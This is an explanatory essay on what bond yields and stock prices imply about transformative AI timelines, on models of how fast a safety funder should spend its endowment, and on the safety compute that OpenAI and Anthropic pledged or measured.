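The real interest rate is *r*, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. People discount the future at rate ρ, which rises with the risk of extinction, and σ measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the interest rate is one percentage point above the growth rate. Growth of 1% a year therefore gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%.

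Rates should not be as high as 31% today, because investors are unsure whether growth will jump, and the jump would come later. Suppose consumption grows by 1% a year for ten years, then either continues at that rate or jumps to 30% a year. With the same ρ and σ, a 30-year inflation-protected bond should pay the following:

| Chance that growth jumps after ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
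|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |

A 20% chance adds only 0.7 percentage points. A bond is worth very little to people who have become hundreds of times richer, so its price depends almost entirely on the chance that this doesn't happen.

Thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded 2.7% in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. A slightly higher ρ, or heavy government borrowing, would produce that yield with no transformative AI at all, so it doesn't show that investors put the chance at 20%. It is evidence, though, that investors don't widely believe explosive growth is nearly certain within ten years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, concluding from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

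AGI could also arrive without raising rates this much. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected US growth of only around 4% by 2050 even after rapid AI progress, and if consumption grew at that rate the formula would give 5%. Greater uncertainty pushes the other way. If growth varies around its average, Chow and colleagues subtract a term from the interest rate:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ − Var/(2σ²)

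Here Var is the variance of consumption growth. People save more when a bad outcome is possible, so AI that might either make them rich or take their jobs could lower interest rates. The argument also fails if AI brings new goods so attractive that rich people still want more money, or if people care only about their consumption relative to everyone else's.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple formula predicts a rise if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

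To see whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. They also shifted the bond data backwards and forwards against the real release dates. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the two tests gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.08 after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For 30 days on either side, the p-values were 0.13 and 0.15. This is moderate evidence of a real effect. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily.

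They then used Metaculus to sort the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. It seems odd that investors would become more pessimistic about growth whenever AI improved faster than forecasters expected, and several economists have offered other explanations.

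One reason interest rates might fall is that most of the gains from AI would go to people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose model has the safe interest rate falling to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, so households compete to save beforehand and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on who is expected to own the AI.

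Yields may also have fallen because good news about AI makes US debt safer, since faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. At that rate, about 0.013 points of extra growth would be enough to explain the 0.09-point fall that the paper reports over 15 days around 17 releases. PIMCO, a large bond investor, attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. This fits the idea that investors came to see the bonds as safer.

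The type of model also seems to matter. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download. The buildout also affects interest rates directly, whatever investors believe about AGI. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, describes data-centre investment pushing US rates up, with weaker housing investment offsetting it for now.

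The fall in bond yields could reflect worse growth prospects, better prospects shared unequally, or safer government debt, so it doesn't show whether the data centres will be profitable. Share prices suggest that investors are more optimistic. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the price of the S&P 500 in May 2026 implied long-run real dividend growth of about 7% a year, assuming that shareholders require a return five percentage points above the yield on safe bonds. If they required only three points more, the implied growth would be about 4.6%. Companies also return much of their cash by buying back shares, and counting buybacks would lower the figure further.

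### If investors lose patience

Forecasts of advanced AI usually assume that companies keep buying more compute. If investors decide that the industry has built too much and stop funding more, compute will grow more slowly and AI may arrive later, which would make forecasts of a later arrival look right. An investor who relies on a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon is therefore relying on other investors to keep believing it.

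*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from spring 2025, predicted that within 12 to 18 months investors would make AI companies pursue profit, drawing money and staff away from building a superhuman AI researcher and towards products such as customer-service agents. So far the reverse has happened. Programming assistants became both a large source of revenue and a tool for AI research, so pursuing profit conflicted with that research much less than the essay predicted. Commenters also objected that Google and other profitable companies could keep going if venture capital ran out, and that governments might step in to avoid losing a race.

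The length of a delay would depend on how much of AI's progress comes from compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

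These two claims have different implications for a slump in investment. Suppose a milestone needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table uses invented growth rates to show how long that would take.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Compute triples each year | Compute grows 1.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
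| 4-fold in both cases | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 4-fold, but 2.5-fold if compute slows | 2.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 1.3-fold in both cases | 5.1 years | 10.3 years |

A severe slump delays the milestone by about a year if algorithms improve quickly regardless of compute, and by more than twice as long if researchers need new compute to find better algorithms. Kaplan's first claim rules out something like the bottom row, in which progress depends mostly on compute. His second claim makes the middle row more likely than the top one.

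A slump would make the chips already installed cheaper to rent, so researchers with money left could run more experiments for a while. But a developer that had to cut costs would probably start with research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. It could have stopped most of its training and experiments without immediately losing those customers, and the algorithmic progress that Kaplan describes would have slowed first.

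## How fast should a safety funder spend when the date is unknown?

A company that buys compute too early can usually rent some of it out, but a safety funder that holds its money too long has no similar fallback. If AGI arrives while half of the endowment is still invested, that half may be useless for safety because the research had to be done beforehand. But work done ten years before AGI may concern systems that nobody uses any more, and the money that paid for it would have grown in the meantime. The funder therefore has to decide what share of its capital to spend each year.

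*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a detailed model of this decision. In the model, a single funder controls all philanthropic money for AI safety and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, for example that it doesn't cause a catastrophe.

### Money, research and influence

The funder has capital *M* and each year spends *x* on research and *y* on influence. The stock of research, *R*, covers technical knowledge and trained researchers. The stock of influence, *I*, is the funder's say in how developers build AGI, which it might gain through personal contacts or legislation. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the yearly changes are

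*M*′ = *r* × *M* − *x* − *y*

*R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*

*I*′ = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25 × *I*

Unspent money grows at the rate *r*. Cook started *r* at 20% a year, because new donors had been joining quickly, and had it fall towards 8.5%, roughly the historical return on US shares.

The powers 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence, so spending everything in one year is wasteful. Research loses 3% of its value annually as methods go out of date, which halves it in about 23 years. Influence halves in under three years, since the developers a funder knows may fall behind others. Influence also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. The factor *c* is the influence that a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 in 2022 and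 expected it to fall eventually to 0.02.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*:

*S* = (γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ measures how well research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If ρ is strongly negative, whichever is scarcer sets the limit. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought the problem was mainly technical but impossible to solve without influencing developers.

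The probability of success if AGI arrives at time *t* follows an S-shaped curve:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Extra preparation does little when success is almost hopeless or almost certain and does most in between. *S*₀ is the preparedness needed for even odds, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The funder then maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the timeline forecast, a log-normal curve fitted to two points such as 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The discount rate *d*, 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work pointless. Capital doesn't appear in *U* at all, so a dollar left over when AGI arrives counts for nothing.

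On the best spending schedule, an extra dollar would do the same amount of good whether the funder spent it on research, spent it on influence or saved it. Cook and Corlouer searched for that schedule numerically, but warn that the search can settle on a worse one.

### From 5% to 35% a year

The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The problem is easy if AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, medium if the chance was 10%, and hard if it was 4%.

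| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending at the time was no more than 3%, below every figure in the table. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%.

A harder problem raises the best spending rate if AGI is near but lowers it if AGI is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades to spare can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with eight years has little to gain from saving. For the same reason, a funder with ten times as much capital should spend a larger share at once.

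According to Cook and Corlouer, earlier proposals to spend just over 1% a year could do as much as 40% worse than the best schedule. Their table instead compares the best schedule with spending 4% a year. The largest gain is 39%, for a problem of medium difficulty with a median date of 2030, and the smallest is under 2%, for a hard problem with a median date of 2050. These percentages are relative, so if spending 4% a year gave a 30% chance of success, a 39% gain would raise it to about 42%. In that case, spending 4% a year would do 28% worse than the best schedule.

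These results are imprecise. For a medium problem and a 2040 median, the table gives a gain of 15%, while the text gives about 30%. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to spending as little as five minutes on some of them. He and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research by people the funder doesn't pay. The funder's schedule hardly matters if others do most of that research.

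Cook later replaced nearly all the single guesses with ranges and looked for simple rules that did well across them. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best rule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few random samples, but these results are a better guide than the 35% rate for a funder that is unsure about most of the inputs. The 35% rate applies only if AGI is near and safety is known to be hard.

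A second version of the model replaces money with a broader stock of skills, people and trust, which the funder can build up or use. In this version, the funder's effort is greatest after the single most likely year for AGI. One commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model, but the result is less odd than it sounds because a log-normal curve has a long tail. A 2022 forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060 peaks in about 2027, and most of the probability falls after that year.

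### The fire alarm

The spending rates in the table above assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and can rush to spend its remaining money. They assumed the funder would spend only part of that money, because it might doubt the alarm and would need time to sell shares and make grants. Money would also be less effective by then. Doubling last-minute spending on research would produce less than 4% more research.

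Even so, being able to spend 10% of its capital over six months raised *U* by 36%. Being able to spend 20% with a year's warning raised it by 56%.

In the main model, counting on an alarm raised the best rate of spending before it, though one might expect a funder to save more for the alarm. A plausible reason is that last-minute work builds on earlier work. In Cook's version, twice as much existing research makes each dollar spent after the alarm 23% more productive. But the direction of the effect is unsettled. In his notes on the later simulation, which includes an alarm, Cook expected that removing it would raise spending.

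Real warnings are also harder to interpret. METR's report on Anthropic in 2026 persuaded some forecasters, but not others, that a superhuman AI researcher was about a year away.

### If money keeps its value after AGI

Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of charitable giving, built a simpler model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year. Once a decade, the funder in his model decides how much to spend, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much safety research it will require. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder benefits from its remaining money; otherwise, everyone dies.

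If the median date for AGI is ten years away, Dickens's funder should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that. With a median of 2050, about thirty years away when he wrote, the rate peaks at 3%. If AGI is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years.

The gap between 5% and 35% exists mainly because leftover money has value in Dickens's model. In an earlier draft, where it had none, the funder spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything at once.

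A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that spending a share *s* of its money gives a funder a 30% + 40% × √*s* chance of a good outcome. If leftover money is worthless, the funder should spend everything, for a 70% chance. If keeping all the money would make a good outcome twice as valuable, it should spend only about 36%, for a 54% chance. In the second case, the funder accepts an extra 16 percentage points of risk to have money to spend after a good outcome.

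Most safety funders would find that trade hard to defend, because no endowment is worth as much as avoiding extinction. Dickens included leftover money because, if funders could buy nothing but safety, the model's best strategy would be to spend heavily on it. He also assumed that a funder can turn any sum into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

The two models differ less than their headline figures suggest. Cook's best constant spending rate under wide uncertainty is 4% to 6%, which is close to Dickens's maximum.

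### An example with two dates

Suppose a funder has 100 to spend, and AGI will come either early, in 2028, or late, in 2040. Spending x now raises the chance of a good outcome by √x percentage points, so spending all 100 adds 10 points. If AGI comes late, half of that early work is still useful, and the funder's savings double before it spends them in the mid-2030s. Any money left unspent when AGI arrives is worthless.

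If *p* is the chance of early AGI, the best share to spend now is

*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²), with *a* = *p* + ½(1 − *p*) and *b*² = 2(1 − *p*)².

The table gives the expected gain in percentage points from three plans.

| Chance of early AGI | Spend everything now | Save everything | Divide in the best way | Share spent now in the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 22% |
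| 50% | 7.5 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 53% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 91% |

Dividing the budget is best in every row because of diminishing returns. The first few grants of any period do the most good, so a funder should pay for some work now even if it thinks AGI will probably come late. If every dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should instead save everything when the chance of early AGI is below 60% and spend everything when it is higher.

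### What is a better forecast worth?

Cook extended the model to estimate how much a funder would gain by correcting its timeline forecast. He compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). In his summary, a funder almost certain of the medium forecast gains 40% by switching to the short one if the short one is correct, while correcting the opposite error gains 20%.

His detailed figures for a problem of medium difficulty suggest that he reversed the two. If the short forecast is right, a funder following the medium schedule scores 0.178 on the model's objective instead of 0.213, so correcting the mistake raises the score by 20%. If the medium forecast is right, a funder following the short schedule scores 0.127 instead of 0.172, so the correction raises the score by 35%. Cook also treats mistaken confidence in a short forecast as the worse error. A funder who makes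 it spends money that could have grown for another decade.

Small changes in the funder's confidence matter much less. Cook found almost no gain when confidence in the short forecast moved by less than 10 percentage points.

The two-date example shows why. When a funder divides its budget in the best way between spending now and saving, the last dollar of each does equal good, so moving a few dollars between them changes very little. If the chance of early AGI rises from 50% to 60%, the best share to spend now rises from 53% to 67%, but a funder that keeps to its old plan loses only about 1% of the benefit. If the chance rises to 90% instead, a shift four times as large, changing the plan improves the outcome by 22%.

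This also limits what a funder should pay for forecasting. Starting from even odds, a study that will move them to either 40% or 60% is worth at most 1.7 of the budget of 100, while a perfectly reliable answer would be worth 32. Most forecast updates are small shifts like the first, so a funder that already divides its money between early and late dates can leave its budget unchanged after many of them.

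A funder that spends less than either forecast justifies should spend more, whichever forecast it believes. Cook thought this was true of safety funders in 2022.

### Too few projects and too few people

The models assume a funder can find something worth paying for, but in 2026, people who could choose grants were scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, spending $10 billion a year would take 100 to about 330 grantmakers.

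A shortage of good projects makes returns diminish faster, which lowers the best rate of spending in Cook and Corlouer's model. But a funder can reduce the shortage by hiring grantmakers and supporting new organisations this year, and so have more good projects to choose from later. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model can't represent this because its returns are fixed.

The time it takes to train people is a stronger argument for starting early. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that policy groups need years to earn trust, and argues that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. In the two-date example, early work kept half its value if AGI came late, and the best share to spend now at even odds was 53%. That share would rise to 76% if early work became one and a half times as valuable because the first researchers had trained others, and fall to 33%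 if early work lost all its value. A funder's view of how well its grants will hold their value can therefore matter as much as its forecast.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the same shortage to argue for looking further ahead. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, there is too little time to train researchers or start organisations, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to use. It concludes that money can do most to prevent an AI takeover if automation comes around 2035, while experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on earlier dates.

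Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be about 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. It warns that it could have reached a different ranking on another day. In the two-date example with even odds, if success in the late case were worth 1.5 times as much as in the early case, the best share to spend now would fall from 53% to about 40%.

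### What will other donors do?

A funder's dollar also does less good if much more money is coming from others. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at its share sale price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's budget by 9% this year, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but by only 1% next year. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that some grantmakers have already raised their spending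 to make the coming jump less abrupt.

Suppose that in the two-date example other donors spend in Kaufman's proportions, 100 now and 1,000 later, and that a small donor thinks early AGI has a 50% chance. A dollar given now then does 2.4 times as much good as a dollar saved and doubled by the later date. Saving would be better only if the dollar grew at least 4.7-fold. If the other donors hold the same investments, their later giving grows too, and the dollar would have to grow more than elevenfold.

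### Investing now to give during an intelligence explosion

Some people think returns of that size are likely. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that markets underestimate how much AI will change the economy, so donors who invest well could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. They also argue that donors don't have to spend their money before AGI arrives. During an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, a funder could use almost any number of AIs as researchers, without the years of recruitment and training that limit safety groups today. They therefore think donors should save most philanthropic money for that period, though the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

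Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that, in a draft, MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a charity funding platform, thinks the share should be 30% to 50%. It expects other donors with AI shares to grow richer just as fast, so a donor whose $1 billion is half of all giving today could wait until that money had grown tenfold and then provide only 1% of the total. Manifund also argues that organisations need time to grow, that funders learn what works from early grants, and that people may have lost much of their influence by the time AI can do everything.

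Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in remarks quoted in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He expects that by then humanity will either have lost or have abundant money for safety. One commenter traced the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, its future could still be enormously better or worse, so he has more reason than Mowshowitz to save money for shaping it.

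The dispute depends heavily on whether money is still useful once the explosion has begun. Suppose the two dates in the example are equally likely, and the funder holds AI stocks that grow tenfold if AGI comes early and halve if it comes late. The table shows the best fraction to spend now.

| What savings can do if AGI comes early | Share to spend now |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is too late | 82% |
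| Half as much good as an ordinary grant of the same size | 30% |
| As much good as an ordinary grant | 13% |

In the first row, AI shares are a poor way to save because the funder gets to use its savings only if AGI comes late, when the shares have lost half their value. A funder saving for a late date should hold something else. In the other two rows, the funder can use the tenfold gain, so waiting becomes attractive. These figures leave out other donors, whose shares would also have grown tenfold.

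Money saved to spend on AI labour later could be less useful than MacAskill and Davidson hope. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on slow lessons from the real world, which AI labour can't speed up. The essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses whether research by people today adds to later AI research or multiplies it. If people produce 10 units and AI later adds 1,000, doubling the human output raises the total by about 1%. But if AI multiplies the value of human work by a hundred, doubling that work doubles the result, and the funder should pay for it now.

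Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and risk, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that she expects AI to do much of the safety work in the "crunch time" after it starts automating AI research. She therefore thinks people should use the time before then for things that inherently take years.

The returns are also uncertain. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that most large safety funders depend on AI shares, so a crash would hit nearly all of them at once. Losses in July 2026 reduced the assets of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, to about $10 billion, according to a Bloomberg report listed by Shapira (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking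 RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*.

Another of Chen's respondents thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled. This is somewhat reassuring if the crash reflects slower progress, but not if investors panic while the technology keeps improving.

### With the dates of 2026

Cook and Corlouer's median dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote. Counting the same number of years from the end of 2026 roughly shows how their results would look with newer forecasts. The last column is an inference from their 2022 results, not a new run of the model.

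| Forecast made in 2026 | Time to the median date | Closest case from 2022 | Implied spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | about 1 year or less | nearer than any | probably above 25–35% |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 6 years | 2030 | 25–35% or more |
| LEAP experts, AGI | about 30 years | 2050 | about 5–15% |

A superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone from the AGI in the model and might appear some time before it. But once one exists, human safety research could have little time left to help. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research.

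Other inputs to the model have changed too. Safety funders can expect far more money than the $4 billion Cook assumed, and in the model a richer funder spends a larger share right away. Influence has probably become more expensive. If the supply of good projects hasn't kept up with the money, returns diminish faster and the best spending rate is lower.

A funder unsure whether to believe the AI Futures Project or LEAP shouldn't simply average the last column. Ignoring investment returns, a funder that spends 5% of its remaining money each year will still have 74% of its endowment after six years, around Metaculus' median date, while one that spends 35% a year will have 8%. If AGI comes then and leftover money is useless, the slow spender will have wasted most of its endowment. If AGI comes in the 2050s, the fast spender will have almost nothing left to fund research in the 2040s, although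 it may have trained many of the people doing that research.

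## How much have laboratories and funders committed to safety?

An AI developer can support safety work with its own chips as well as with money. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023, when it formed a team called Superalignment to work on getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to this problem over the next four years.

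### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains the pledge with a forecast that superintelligence, though it seemed far off, could arrive within the decade. OpenAI gave itself until mid-2027 to solve the main technical problems, about two and a half years before the decade would end. Because it was also unsure how fast AI would develop, it chose to focus on the harder target of superintelligence instead of AGI.

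The plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at vast scale. To get there, the team would use AI to help people judge work that is hard to check, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them.

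OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% to 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

The base was fixed at the 2023 level, so the pledge shrank as a share of OpenAI's compute under any of these readings. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies that it will grow about 2.5-fold a year after that. The table assumes that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured only the compute it was already using. The percentages would be higher if it had also signed contracts for more.

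| Reading of the pledge | Share of all compute, mid-2023 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The team got far less than it expected. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

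Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence after Altman returned. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

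All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. If the pledge allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken it. But the team no longer existed by the end of its first year.

Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. The move could be sensible, and the original announcement had expected many teams to contribute, but it also made the pledge harder to check. In the summer of 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This was a different promise, because the original covered only work on superintelligence and only the compute secured by July 2023.

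These accounts do not suggest that OpenAI withheld chips from the team because it had come to expect superintelligence later. The forecast helped justify the pledge but gave the team no claim on the chips when other teams wanted them. A safety team has to ask its own managers for the computing power it was promised, and cannot sue as a cloud company can when a customer breaks a take-or-pay contract.

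### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, provides a measurement rather than a commitment, and proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute.

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety. The research and development total excludes compute used to serve customers. Within the portion used for research that AI carries out itself, Anthropic put the safety share at about 12%, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

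The 12% is a share of AI-driven research compute, which is already counted in the 6% for all research compute, so the two can't be added. If AI-driven research used a quarter of all research compute, it would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety's share of the rest would be 4%. If AI-driven research grows and 12% of its compute still goes to safety, safety's overall share will rise even if Anthropic's priorities don't change. This may already be happening, because Anthropic's model Claude led about 1% of the company's research in March and 26% in August.

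Anthropic calls both figures conservative. When compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. But the figures come from a single week, which is a small sample, and they depend on staff's best efforts to label the work.

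Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to prospectus figures cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If AI research took between half and three-quarters of that, the 6% of research compute spent on safety comes to roughly $170 million to $250 million a quarter, excluding salaries. That is 3% to 4.5% of all Anthropic's compute spending. Within research compute, where the categories match, Anthropic spent about $16 on other work for each dollar on safety.

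The 20% of compute that OpenAI promised to safety can't be compared directly with the 6% that Anthropic gave. OpenAI's figure was a share of a fixed stock of compute, to be used over four years on one problem. Anthropic's is a share of one week's research compute and covers safety work in general.

Anthropic did not disclose a safety budget in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The company told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. Yet it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI.

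The public prospectus helps explain why a safety budget would be hard to find. Gan reports that Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool that it can move between research, customers and internal use, and judges the pool as a whole rather than by type of work. Anthropic can therefore give safety more chips when a danger appears and take them back just as easily.

Anthropic warned investors that new models might come too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This risk is a reason to prepare early, but Anthropic did not use it to set a target for safety compute. It also wrote that frequent, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier, because new models drive its revenue.

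Anthropic has sometimes postponed releases or limited who could use a model at first for safety reasons. But Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as ruling out Anthropic slowing down alone. Anthropic says it would expect its compute figures to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace, so its 6% partly reflects what it expects rivals to do.

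Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI do not appear to have published a comparable share. Anthropic wants other developers to report one regularly, but there is no standard definition of safety work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no minimum for safety compute. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

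### Who should give up the compute?

A developer that wants to give more compute to safety has to take it from something else. Gan fixed safety's share of compute at 5% in a model of racing laboratories, but lets it vary in a model of a single laboratory. Gan assumes that this laboratory starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The 5% is a share of all compute, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute and would be somewhat lower on the same scale.

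The model covers the same 18 months as the racing one, from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. During that time there is a risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the risk builds up with each month that a dangerous system is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both parts from then on. The speed of learning, compared with the speed at the starting share, is

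½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%),

where *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. Doubling *s* to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At the starting share, the danger from a given level of capability halves about every eight months. With a safety share of 14.8%, it halves about every six.

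Gan assumes the probabilities of catastrophe in his model. The 75% chance without extra safety work again comes from the AI Futures Project, and he also tries 25%. He set the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgements. Because these inputs are assumed, the model can be used to compare policies but can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

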